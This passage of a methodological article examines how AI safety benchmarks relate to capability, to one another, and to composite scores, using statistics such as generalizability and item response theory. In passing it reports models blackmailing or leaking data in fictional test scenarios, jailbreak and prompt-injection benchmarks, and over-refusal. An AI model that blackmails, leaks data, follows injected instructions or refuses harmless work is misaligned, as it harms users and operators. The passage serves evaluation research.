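| BBQ, disambiguated questions | Social bias when the text supplies the answer | +0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias when the text leaves the answer open | −0.37 |
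| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so by this measure ETHICS behaves like another capability test. The way a benchmark is scored can affect its correlation with capability as much as its subject does. Ren and colleagues calculated two measures of how well models' confidence matched their accuracy on MMLU. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, but root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20.

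Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. The "hibiscus" benchmark, for example, would probably be unrelated to capability. When the correlation is high, readers learn little from the benchmark that they wouldn't learn from a capability test. The improvement may still be real, because a more capable model may make fewer moral mistakes.

Capability can also make an agent look less safe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so part of Llama-3.1-8B's high score may come from incompetence. Li and colleagues found that 24 of their 40 benchmarks report safety but not how well the agent does ordinary work. They recommend comparing the safety of agents that are equally successful at harmless tasks.

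### Adjusting for capability

Partial correlation estimates how strongly two scores agree among models of similar capability. If r is the correlation between two scores, and a and b are their correlations with capability, the partial correlation is

(r − ab) / √( (1 − a²)(1 − b²) ).

Suppose a safety score and a measure of real-world conduct correlate at 0.5, and each correlates at 0.7 with capability. The partial correlation controlling for capability is (0.5 − 0.49) / 0.51 = 0.02, so capability accounts for almost all of the agreement.

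Wang and colleagues used a rank-based version of this method. They predicted each model's rank on both measures from its capability rank, then correlated the two sets of prediction errors. Their capability score averages MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

They compared the safety benchmarks with three outside measures: how well models completed 40 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, avoided blackmail and leaks in 100 decisions in fictional scenarios, and resisted three jailbreaks applied to 50 harmful requests.

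| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity, adjusted | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

More capable models completed more tasks, as expected. After the adjustment, none of the three safety scores correlated detectably with task success. But a test on about 20 models can reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.6, so weaker correlations may exist.

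More capable models also tended to behave less safely in the fictional scenarios, but the 95% interval for the correlation of −0.44 runs from −0.85 to +0.09, which includes zero. When Wang and colleagues later added 19 newer models, the correlation weakened to −0.16 across all 40 and was +0.07 among the new ones alone. That change could also be chance, so it's unclear whether capability is consistently related to this kind of misconduct.

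The knowledge tests leave much of the difference in safety scores unexplained. Three models with similar capability scores, o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3, had safety scores of 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19 in these scenarios. Some of that difference might still reflect ability, because MMLU and GPQA don't test planning or tool use.

The strongest result is the agreement between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, with a correlation of +0.72 across 19 models. The 95% interval, which allows for similarity between models from the same developer, runs from +0.17 to +0.97. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so their agreement is evidence that they capture that behaviour, not that they measure safety in general. The agreement doesn't seem to come from some models refusing everything, because AgentHarm scores were unrelated to how often models refused harmless requests.

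Two models had no usable AgentHarm results, so Wang and colleagues tried every combination of scores for them. The correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78, but the interval included zero in the less favourable cases.

Wang and colleagues ran only the fictional scenarios and the jailbreak test on the newer models. They did not run AgentHarm, InjecAgent or AgentDojo on them, so the +0.72 applies only to models from 2024 and 2025.

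### Fifty-six benchmarks and the concepts they share

In a much larger study of chat benchmarks, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks into 11 concepts, such as reasoning, refusal and bias, using the description in each benchmark's original paper. They then compared the models' rankings on every pair of benchmarks.

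The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks, leaving 48. Four of the eight were saturated, meaning that the best models scored barely higher than the middle ones, and the other four mainly tested whether models followed the required answer format.

Reasoning benchmarks ranked models similarly to one another, and so did knowledge benchmarks. This is convergent evidence that the benchmarks in each group measure the same ability. But reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another, so there was little discriminant evidence that the two groups measure different abilities.

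Within the groups of benchmarks for refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising unsafe content), correlations between pairs of benchmarks were often close to zero or negative. On average, correlations were 0.29 higher between benchmarks in the same capability group than between those in the same safety group.

Refusal benchmarks had an average correlation of −0.42 with over-refusal benchmarks, so models that do well on one kind tend to do badly on the other.

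How benchmarks collect and mark answers often mattered more to their agreement than their subject did. Desai and colleagues tested whether two benchmarks agreed more when they shared a concept or when both used a language model as judge. Sharing a language-model judge strongly predicted agreement, with a coefficient of 0.53, while sharing a concept did not (−0.06). When the researchers separated three answer formats instead of two, sharing a concept did predict agreement, but only half as strongly as sharing a format.

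This also affects how to read the +0.72 correlation between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, since both use a language model to grade answers. Wang and colleagues got +0.67 when they replaced the AgentHarm score with refusal rates from a different company's judge. The agreement therefore doesn't depend on one company's judge, though some of it could still come from the shared format.

A benchmark labelled as a test of bias can also measure reasoning. In one BBQ question, the model is told only that Maria and John go to the gym together, and is then asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Ren and colleagues' +0.77 for BBQ's disambiguated questions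 is consistent with this. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish for a new model. A rise in that score may reflect better reasoning without any reduction in bias.

Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released since, and eight of their nine main results held in both groups. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer models (0.38 compared with 0.21). All the benchmarks use single prompts, so the results may not carry over to agents.

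### What follows when benchmarks disagree

A benchmark can be valid even if it agrees little with others. Wang and colleagues did not expect their agent benchmarks to agree, because recognising a risk, ignoring an attacker's instructions and refusing a harmful user are different behaviours. Desai and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks that share a label, since a concept such as bias may have several parts. They compare this to the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not be correlated.

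This is a good defence of the individual benchmarks, but it weakens the case for using any one of them to measure overall safety. If resisting hidden instructions and refusing harmful tasks are separate, a good AgentHarm score is little evidence that an agent will withstand prompt injection. One score can't replace another, whether the rankings differ because the behaviours differ or because one benchmark measures its behaviour badly.

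Finding out which explanation is right requires two benchmarks of the same behaviour and enough models tested on both. InjecAgent and AgentDojo would be a natural pair, but the five models that Wang and colleagues had for AgentDojo are too few. Even with 20 models, the 95% range for the rank correlation between two unrelated rankings is about ±0.45, and with 40 it is ±0.31.

The models should also resemble the ones a user has to choose between. A set that runs from very weak to very strong models can produce a high correlation even if the benchmarks rank all the strong ones differently.

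Without such evidence, it makes sense to choose the benchmark closest to the intended use. A company whose agent reads emails from strangers has good reason to care about hidden instructions. GPT-4.1-nano is 62 points ahead of Llama-3.1-8B on InjecAgent, and Llama's lead on AgentHarm does not reduce the risk from hidden instructions.

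## Testing whether a combined safety score is reliable

Evaluators often combine benchmarks into one composite score, even when the benchmarks rank models differently. This is convenient for a customer or official who needs a single ranking, but the ranking can depend on how the evaluator combines the benchmarks and which benchmarks and test conditions the evaluator happened to choose.

### How the combining rule can decide the winner

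Suppose two models take the same three benchmarks:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Mean | Median | Lowest score | Benchmarks won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 99 | 60 | 60 | 73.0 | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Second model | 70 | 65 | 65 | 66.7 | 65 | 65 | 2 |

The first model has the higher mean because its 29-point lead on benchmark 1 outweighs its two 5-point deficits. The second model has the higher median and the higher minimum, and it wins on more benchmarks. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) points out that taking a mean assumes the scores are all of the same kind, so that a point is worth the same on every benchmark. Counting wins avoids this assumption but doesn't account for the size of each win.

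According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), many well-known suites still use the mean by default, although critics have long objected that one extreme score can dominate it. The paper also shows how to calculate how many benchmarks a developer would have to train a model on for it to rank first. Here the second model is 6.33 points behind on the mean, or 19 points in total. Raising its score on benchmark 1 from 70 to 89 would produce a tie, even if its other scores stayed the same.

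With more than two models, evaluators often use the average win rate, which is the share of rival models that a model beats on each benchmark, averaged over the benchmarks. Some report the average rank instead. *fev-bench* (2025) proves that the two always give the same order, because for M models

average win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1) / (M − 1).

Agreement between them is therefore not extra evidence for a ranking.

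The average win rate also depends on which other models are in the table. Suppose two more models score between 70 and 99 on benchmark 1 and below 60 on the others. The first model now outscores all three other models on benchmark 1 and two of the three on each of the other benchmarks, so its average win rate is 78%. The second model outscores none on benchmark 1 and all three on the others, so its average is 67%. The first model now ranks above the second, although neither model's scores have changed.

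A head-to-head majority avoids this problem by comparing two models only with each other and choosing the one that wins more benchmarks. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) favors it over the average win rate under certain assumptions about how the rankings are structured. Without such assumptions, it can produce a cycle in which P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each on two of three benchmarks.

The right rule for combining scores depends on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. If it can, a weighted mean makes sense. If it can't, the lowest score is more useful. As with scenario weights, evaluators should choose the rule before they see the results.

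### Splitting up the variation in scores

Even if everyone agrees to combine scores by taking their mean, a different selection of benchmarks might rank the models differently. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out for educational tests in 1972, estimates how likely that is. It splits the variation in scores into parts that come from the models, the benchmarks, the test set-ups and their interactions. A set-up is the way the evaluator runs the model, such as asking it a question directly or placing it inside agent software.

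An interaction between model and benchmark is the part of a score that can't be explained by the model's average and the benchmark's average. If model P scores 90 on a bias benchmark and 50 on a sycophancy benchmark, and model Q scores 80 and 60, both models average 70. Scores average 30 points higher on the bias benchmark. Based on these averages, both models should score 85 on it, but P scores 5 points higher and Q scores 5 points lower. The differences between P and Q are therefore entirely due to interaction.

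| Source of variation | Example | Effect on the order of models |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One model is safer on average across all conditions | The difference that the composite should detect |
| Benchmark, set-up, or the two together | One benchmark is harder for every model | None, if all models take the same tests |
| Model by benchmark | One model does well on bias but badly on sycophancy | Can change the order; averages out over more benchmarks |
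| Model by set-up | Agent software makes one model safer and another less safe | Can change the order; averages out over more set-ups |
| Residual | Effects of one exact combination, and chance | Can change the order; averages out over more of either |

The generalizability coefficient is the share of variation in the averaged score that reflects lasting differences between models. If every model takes every benchmark in every set-up, it is

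G = V(model) / [ V(model) + V(model × set-up)/nₛ + V(model × benchmark)/n_b + V(residual)/(nₛ × n_b) ],

where V is a variance, nₛ the number of set-ups and n_b the number of benchmarks. A coefficient of 1 means that other benchmarks and set-ups of the same kind would give the same order, and 0 means that the order is all noise.

Suppose the variances are 1 for model, 0.5 for model by set-up, 6 for model by benchmark and 2 for the residual. The last column gives the chance that the composite puts two randomly chosen models in the right order. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this chance is ½ + arcsin(√G)/π.

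| Set-ups | Benchmarks | Calculation | G | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 / (1 + 0.125 + 1.5 + 0.125) | 0.36 | 71% |
| 4 | 12 | 1 / (1 + 0.125 + 0.5 + 0.042) | 0.60 | 78% |
| 12 | 4 | 1 / (1 + 0.042 + 1.5 + 0.042) | 0.39 | 71% |

Tripling the number of benchmarks helps far more than tripling the number of set-ups, because most of the noise comes from models doing well on some benchmarks and badly on others. With four benchmarks, even an unlimited number of set-ups would raise the coefficient only to 0.40. Reaching 0.80 with four set-ups would take 52 benchmarks.

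This coefficient applies only to rankings. When the level of a score matters, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, recommends the dependability coefficient, which also counts differences in difficulty between benchmarks as noise. If the difficulty of the four benchmarks in the example also had a variance of 20, this would add 20/4 = 5 to the denominator, and the coefficient would fall from 0.36 to 0.13. Comparing composites from different sets of benchmarks, as with suites A and B, requires this stricter measure.

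### Six models, four benchmarks and four set-ups

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied this method to six models and four safety benchmarks with 2,617 items in total. The models were GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The benchmarks tested social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, and whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones (a mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench).

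Each model answered the items in four set-ups. In the first, it received only the question. In the second, called ReAct, it could reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. In the third, a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first copy could revise it once. In the fourth, called map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, answered them separately and combined the results.

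Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan in advance and collected 62,808 answers, of which 60,112 remained after exclusions. The largest exclusion was 2,000 sycophancy answers that were supposed to come from Gemini 3 Pro but had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The variation in the remaining pass-or-fail results broke down as follows:

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
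| Model by benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Set-up by benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model by set-up | 0.5% |
| Set-up | 0.5% |
| Remaining variation between answers | 77.6% |

(The shares don't add up to exactly 100% because some combinations are missing.)

Benchmark choice explains about 33 times as much variation as set-up does. Most of that reflects difficulty, since models asked directly passed 90.8% of the BBQ items but only 33.8% of the sycophancy items. A harder benchmark lowers every model's score without changing their order. The interaction between model and benchmark matters more for a composite, because it explains more of the variation (1.9%) than the overall difference between models does (1.5%).

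The small share for set-ups is an average, and some individual effects are large. Map-reduce lowered the overall safe rate by 7.3 points, while the other two set-ups each lowered it by 0.8. On the sycophancy items, map-reduce lowered Opus's safe rate from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama's from 11.0% to 29.8%. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the average over all models rose by only 0.4 points.

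An average can also mislead when a model has no result on one benchmark. With direct questions, Gemini's overall safe rate was 89.6% and Opus's was 85.2%, but Gemini's figure leaves out sycophancy, the benchmark on which models scored lowest. Without sycophancy, Opus's rate would be about 94%, higher than Gemini's.

### What an interval from 0 to 0.879 means

Gringras calculated the generalizability coefficient from five models' safe rates in all 16 combinations of benchmark and set-up, leaving out Gemini. The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The published variance for models implies a standard deviation of about 2.6 points between their lasting levels, compared with about 4.5 points for the noise in the composite. Gringras projects that twelve benchmarks and eight set-ups would raise the coefficient to 0.51.

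The interval for the coefficient is wide because there are only five models. The 60,000 answers make each model's safe rate precise, but they provide little information about how much models in general differ. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) describes the same problem with benchmarks that use a language model as judge. Even if an evaluator knew five models' true levels exactly, the 95% interval for the variance among models of that kind would run from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. With 42 unrelated models, it would run from 0.68 to 1.6 times. The interval for the coefficient is also rough, because Gringras calculated it by repeatedly drawing five models at random from the same five, with repeats allowed. Fewer than 4% of such draws contain all five models.

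The composite would order a random pair of models no better than chance at the bottom of the interval and would get about 89% of pairs right at the top. We therefore can't tell from the study whether this composite is useless or very good, and that is enough reason not to base a decision to release a model on it. As Gringras says, the study doesn't show that the reliability is zero.

Other analyses are also inconclusive. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark gives an estimate of 0.58, and a method that can include Gemini gives 0.37, but both intervals run from 0 to nearly 0.9. The result also applies only to this mix of benchmarks, none of which tests harmful actions by agents.

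Gringras's earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gives older figures for this study. It reports a coefficient of 0.000 with an interval from 0 to 0.752, attributes 19.3% of the variation to benchmarks and 0.4% to set-ups, and concludes that no composite from these data has any reliability. The version of 1 October 2026 replaces those figures. It reports that the data before exclusions still give a coefficient of 0.00, so the change comes from the exclusions, which include the answers from the wrong Gemini model. The old conclusion was too strong even for the old figures, because an interval that reaches 0.752 can't establish that the reliability is zero.

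### The effect of answer format

Gringras noticed that map-reduce often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. The model received the full question at the start and the end, but the sub-questions in between rarely included the options. Putting the options back recovered between 40% and 91% of the lost safety score for four of five models, and none for Llama. Part of map-reduce's apparent effect may therefore come from the change in format.

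A separate experiment tested format directly. Five models answered 220 matched items in multiple-choice and open-ended form, for 4,400 answers in total:

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| Factual recall about AI (not a safety test) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 points |
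| MMLU (not a safety test) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

(The earlier post gives 16.2 points for BBQ, another superseded figure.)

The safety gaps run from about 5 to 20 points, but the scorer changed along with the format. A program extracted the chosen option from multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps may reflect differences between the scorers as well as changes in the models' behaviour. Scores on MMLU and factual recall did not rise, so the judge was probably not equally lenient on everything, but it could still have been lenient on the safety items because its instructions differed for each benchmark. Having people mark a sample of answers in both formats, without knowing which model wrote each one, would help to separate the two causes.

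Test format can change how models rank. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led Opus by 15 points in multiple-choice form but trailed it by 15 in open-ended form. If sycophancy counted for a quarter of a composite, switching formats would shift the difference between the two models' composite scores by 7.5 points. Evaluators who want to draw general conclusions about models should therefore also vary the format.

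Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, which could bias both experiments. Without Opus, the average effect of map-reduce is still 5.6 points, down from 7.3.

### Why more tasks may not steady a leaderboard

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in tests of agents' abilities. Its main data are 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 kinds of agent software. The benchmarks test skills such as coding, web browsing and customer service.

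In one study, reliability depended on what the leaderboard was supposed to rank. For complete systems, meaning a model together with particular agent software, the reliability coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 on every benchmark. For the underlying models, it was between 0.148 and 0.841. If a model works especially well with one piece of software, that is an advantage to a customer who will use both, but it is noise to someone who wants to know which model is better in general.

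More tasks reduce the noise from the choice of tasks (the sampling error within one benchmark) but not the noise from the choice of software. With unlimited tasks, the coefficient for ranking models on one benchmark would rise only to

V(model) / [ V(model) + V(model × software)/n ],

where n is the number of kinds of software. Most of the nine benchmarks had only two, and none had more than three. Hardy and colleagues estimate that endless similar tasks would add at most about 0.10 to any benchmark's coefficient. For Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, it would go from 0.148 to 0.153.

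Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks helped much more, raising the projected coefficient for ranking models across varied tasks from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. A statistical estimate of each model's general level also agreed better with four outside benchmarks than a plain average of scores did (average Kendall's tau rank correlation of 0.79 versus 0.46). Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and the intervals for the improvement all included or touched zero.

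Combining safety benchmarks will probably help less. The nine benchmarks measure capability, and Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks agree with one another much more than safety benchmarks do. Gringras's projection for safety is only 0.51, even with twelve benchmarks. The two studies used different models and scales, so this comparison is rough. Both coefficients depend on the models in the sample. If the models are closely matched, the coefficient is lower even when the benchmarks are good, because there is less real difference to detect.

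The choice of judge can set a similar limit. Anand analysed 350,000 judgments of 42 systems, each a combination of a model and a prompt. When a single judge rates all the answers, the coefficient can't exceed V(system) / [ V(system) + V(system × judge) ], however many items there are. On MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, this limit was 0.60 when the pool of possible judges included weak and outdated models, and 0.80 when it contained only six current ones. If one judge marks every benchmark in a safety composite, adding benchmarks may not remove the judge's bias towards particular models.

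### When a combined score is still defensible

A composite is easiest to defend when its benchmarks cover exactly what the user cares about. Suppose a company needs a model to do well on four specific behaviours and has fixed their weights in advance. A model that is unusually good at one of them then has a real advantage, so the variation between model and benchmark belongs with the signal. In the worked example with four benchmarks and four set-ups, the coefficient becomes

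(1 + 1.5) / (1 + 1.5 + 0.125 + 0.125) = 0.91,

compared with 0.36 when the benchmarks stand for safety in general. The scores are the same, but the claim is narrower. The company can say which model did better on these four benchmarks, though not which is safer overall.

Averaging also makes sense if the benchmarks measure the same behaviour and rank models similarly. If the model-by-benchmark variance in the example were 0.6 instead of 6, four benchmarks and four set-ups would give a coefficient of 0.71. Checking this requires many models that differ from one another. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and warn that many were modified versions of a few base models, so even a sample that large can provide much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

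When there are too few models for a precise coefficient, Anand recommends reporting the smallest difference that the composite can detect:

1.96 × √(2 × noise variance).

This doesn't require an estimate of how much models differ in general, so it is usually more precise. In Anand's data, its interval was about ±7% of the estimate, while the interval for the variance between systems was more than ±100%. Applying the formula to the noise in Gringras's composite gives about 13 points. Across all four set-ups, Opus had a safe rate of 80.5%, and GPT-5.2, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek were between 66.8% and 70.5%. These rates give larger benchmarks more weight, so the comparison is approximate. The order of those four models could easily change with other benchmarks, and even Opus's ten-point lead is not quite large enough to rule out a change in its rank.

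A reliable composite can still be the wrong basis for a decision. The model with scores of 99, 60 and 60 has the higher mean, but a score of 99 for refusing to help with weapons doesn't protect a user from an agent that leaks private data. When deciding whether to release a model, requiring a minimum score on each benchmark is usually safer than requiring a minimum average. Gringras leaves the composite out of the proposed reporting format and gives a safe rate for every combination of benchmark and set-up.

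## Placing results from several benchmarks on a common scale

Averaging percentages treats a point on an easy benchmark as worth the same as a point on a hard one. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, avoids this. It estimates how difficult each item is and how strongly each model has the tested attribute, and puts both on one scale. Exam boards use it to compare students who sat different papers. Evaluators can use it to compare models tested on different benchmarks, if the benchmarks overlap enough.

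### How item response theory works

The two-parameter version gives the probability that a model passes an item:

P = σ( a(θ − b) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The model's underlying level, θ (theta), could be how strongly it tends to refuse harmful requests, for example. The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale, and a model whose level equals b passes the item half the time. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of passing rises as θ increases past b. The function σ turns any number into a probability.

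Suppose all the items in one suite have a difficulty of −1, all the items in another have a difficulty of +1, and a = 2 throughout. The expected scores are:

| Model's level | Easy suite (b = −1) | Hard suite (b = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 88% | 12% |
| θ = 1 | 98% | 50% |
| θ = 2 | 99.8% | 88% |

When a model improves from 0 to 1 on the common scale, its score rises by 10 points on the easy suite and 38 on the hard one. Improving from 1 to 2 adds less than 2 points on the easy suite and another 38 on the hard one. A developer could truthfully report any of these gains.

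Software estimates the parameters by finding the values that best fit the whole table of passes and failures. Two models can then get comparable estimates of θ even if they answered different items, because the formula accounts for the difficulty of those items.

The formula also gives the information an item provides about a model, which is a² × P(1 − P). For a model at θ = 1, each item in the hard suite provides 1 unit and each item in the easy suite provides 0.07. The standard error of θ is one divided by the square root of the total information, so the 95% margin of error is ±0.20 with a hundred hard items and ±0.74 with a hundred easy ones. The easy suite is saturated for this model, which passes nearly all of its items, so each one adds little information about θ.

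### What two suites need to have in common

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every θ and b leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every θ and b while halving every a. So if an evaluator fits the model to two suites separately, a level of 1 on the first has no fixed relation to a level of 1 on the second.

Connecting the scales is called linking, and it requires either shared items or shared models. Suppose two models took both suites. On suite A's scale their levels are 0 and 1, and on suite B's scale they are −1 and 1. The conversion is then

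level on A's scale = (level on B's scale + 1) / 2,

so a model at 0.5 on suite B would be at 0.75 on suite A's scale. A straight line fits any two points, so two shared models can't reveal whether the conversion is any good. A third model can. If it is at 0 on suite B, it should be at 0.5 on suite A. If it is actually at 0.9, the suites disagree about that model in a way that no rescaling can fix.

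This kind of disagreement limits the precision of the link. If converted levels are typically off by 0.5, four shared models give a standard error of 0.5 / √4 = 0.25 in the position of the whole scale, and 25 shared models give 0.1. Adding shared models does not reduce the typical error of 0.5 in any single model's converted level.

Suites A and B share no items or models, so nobody can link them from their published results. The simplest remedy is to run model 1 on suite B, which makes linking unnecessary. Linking is more useful when that run is impossible, for instance because a developer has withdrawn an old model or a benchmark's makers keep its items private.

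Overlap is also not enough if the suites measure different attributes. If the same models took a test of refusal and a test of truthfulness, the software would still produce a single scale, but a model's position on it would reflect a mix of refusal and truthfulness.

### Equating and concordance

Educational testing has a stricter standard, called equating, for treating scores on two tests as interchangeable. Specialists usually list five conditions, and suites A and B fail at least two of them:

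| Condition | What it requires | Suites A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Same attribute | Both tests measure the same thing | Doubtful, since one is mostly direct requests and the other mostly agent tasks |
| Equal reliability | Both tests are equally precise | Fails, with 100 items against 1,000 |
| Symmetry | Converting a score to the other test and back returns the original score | Depends on the method |
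| Equity | No test-taker has a reason to prefer one test | Fails, since the developer of a model that is weak at agent tasks would choose suite A |
| Population invariance | The conversion is the same for every group of test-takers | Unknown without shared models |

Predicting one score from the other by regression violates the symmetry requirement. Predictions shrink towards the average, so converting a very high score to the other test and back would return a lower score.

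When two tests fail these conditions, a concordance table is a weaker alternative. It matches scores that have the same rank in a group that took both tests. The best-known example matches the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. For the five models P to T in the earlier rank correlation example, we can sort each benchmark's scores from highest to lowest and match 95% with 72%, 90% with 70%, 85% with 60%, 80% with 45% and 70% with 40%.

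A concordance describes only the group whose scores were used to build it. It also doesn't make the tests measure the same thing, and it becomes less useful the less the tests agree. In the example, the concordance matches 80% on the first benchmark to 45% on the second, but the model that scored 80% on the first scored 40% on the second. The error is small because the two benchmarks rank the models almost identically. The privacy benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared had rankings with an average correlation of only 0.29, so a concordance between them would be close to guesswork.

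### Epoch AI's scale for capability

The most ambitious attempt to put AI benchmarks on a common scale is about capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the study. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, so the researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks to make sure that the remaining models had benchmarks in common.

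Item-level results are often unavailable, so Ho and colleagues applied the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks, replacing the chance of passing an item with the average score. They fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

One number per model predicted the scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks that had more than 25 results. The exceptions followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that required working out where a photo was taken, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Because the method uses whole benchmarks, splitting one in half and entering both halves would double the weight of its items without adding information.

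The scale works as well as it does because capability benchmarks mostly rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one large component behind the scores and a second that is borderline significant. Models that score high on the second component are good at agent tasks but bad at vision and mathematics.

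Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so every other score is relative to those two. The index includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes contain little information.

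The methodology also shows why a benchmark needs a slope as well as a difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but a model at 140 would score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 would score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI looks harder than WeirdML for weaker models and easier for stronger ones, so adding a fixed number of points can't convert one benchmark's scores into the other's.

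A single overall score hides differences that matter to users. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but software scores of 164 for Astra and 167 for Fable. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a software score of 167 means the model does as well on software benchmarks as would be expected of a model with an overall score of 167. The domain scores can't be used to tell whether models are improving faster at software than at mathematics, because the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace.

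The published values also change over time. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Fable 5.1 a general index of 166. That is two points above the figure in Lee's article, where Fable and Astra are also two points apart. A likely reason is that Epoch AI fits all the models together. According to its *FAQ*, new data can therefore shift a model's value even when the model's own results haven't changed. Anyone comparing two index values should take both from the same date.

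A common scale also does not make the benchmarks more realistic. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Eight safety benchmarks and three factors

A single safety scale would require safety benchmarks to agree with one another, as capability benchmarks do. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they agree, using eight benchmarks, 5,255 items and up to 192 models. Two of the four authors work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the other two are independent.

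They first fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave every AI model eight levels, one per benchmark. They then used factor analysis on the 134 AI models with a valid result on every item to look for a small number of underlying factors that could explain why some of the levels rise and fall together.

One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three factors after the benchmarks most closely related to each:

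| Factor | Benchmarks | Type of scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Smaller specialised programs |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Text matching |

Models score higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench when they refuse harmful requests, and higher on OR-Bench-Hard when they answer harmless requests that look harmful. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.89 with each other and between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard scores. Models therefore differ on these benchmarks mostly in how readily they refuse anything that looks dangerous.

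Averaging the three raw scores cancels out much of what they have in common. A model that refuses everything would score 100% on two of the benchmarks and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 67%. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging raises the average correlation between the three benchmarks from −0.18 to +0.78, and 25 well-chosen items then reproduce the combined ranking with a correlation of 0.96 instead of 0.79. But the model that refuses everything now averages 100%, so the reversed average, though a good measure of strictness, is a poor measure of whether a model is safe and useful.

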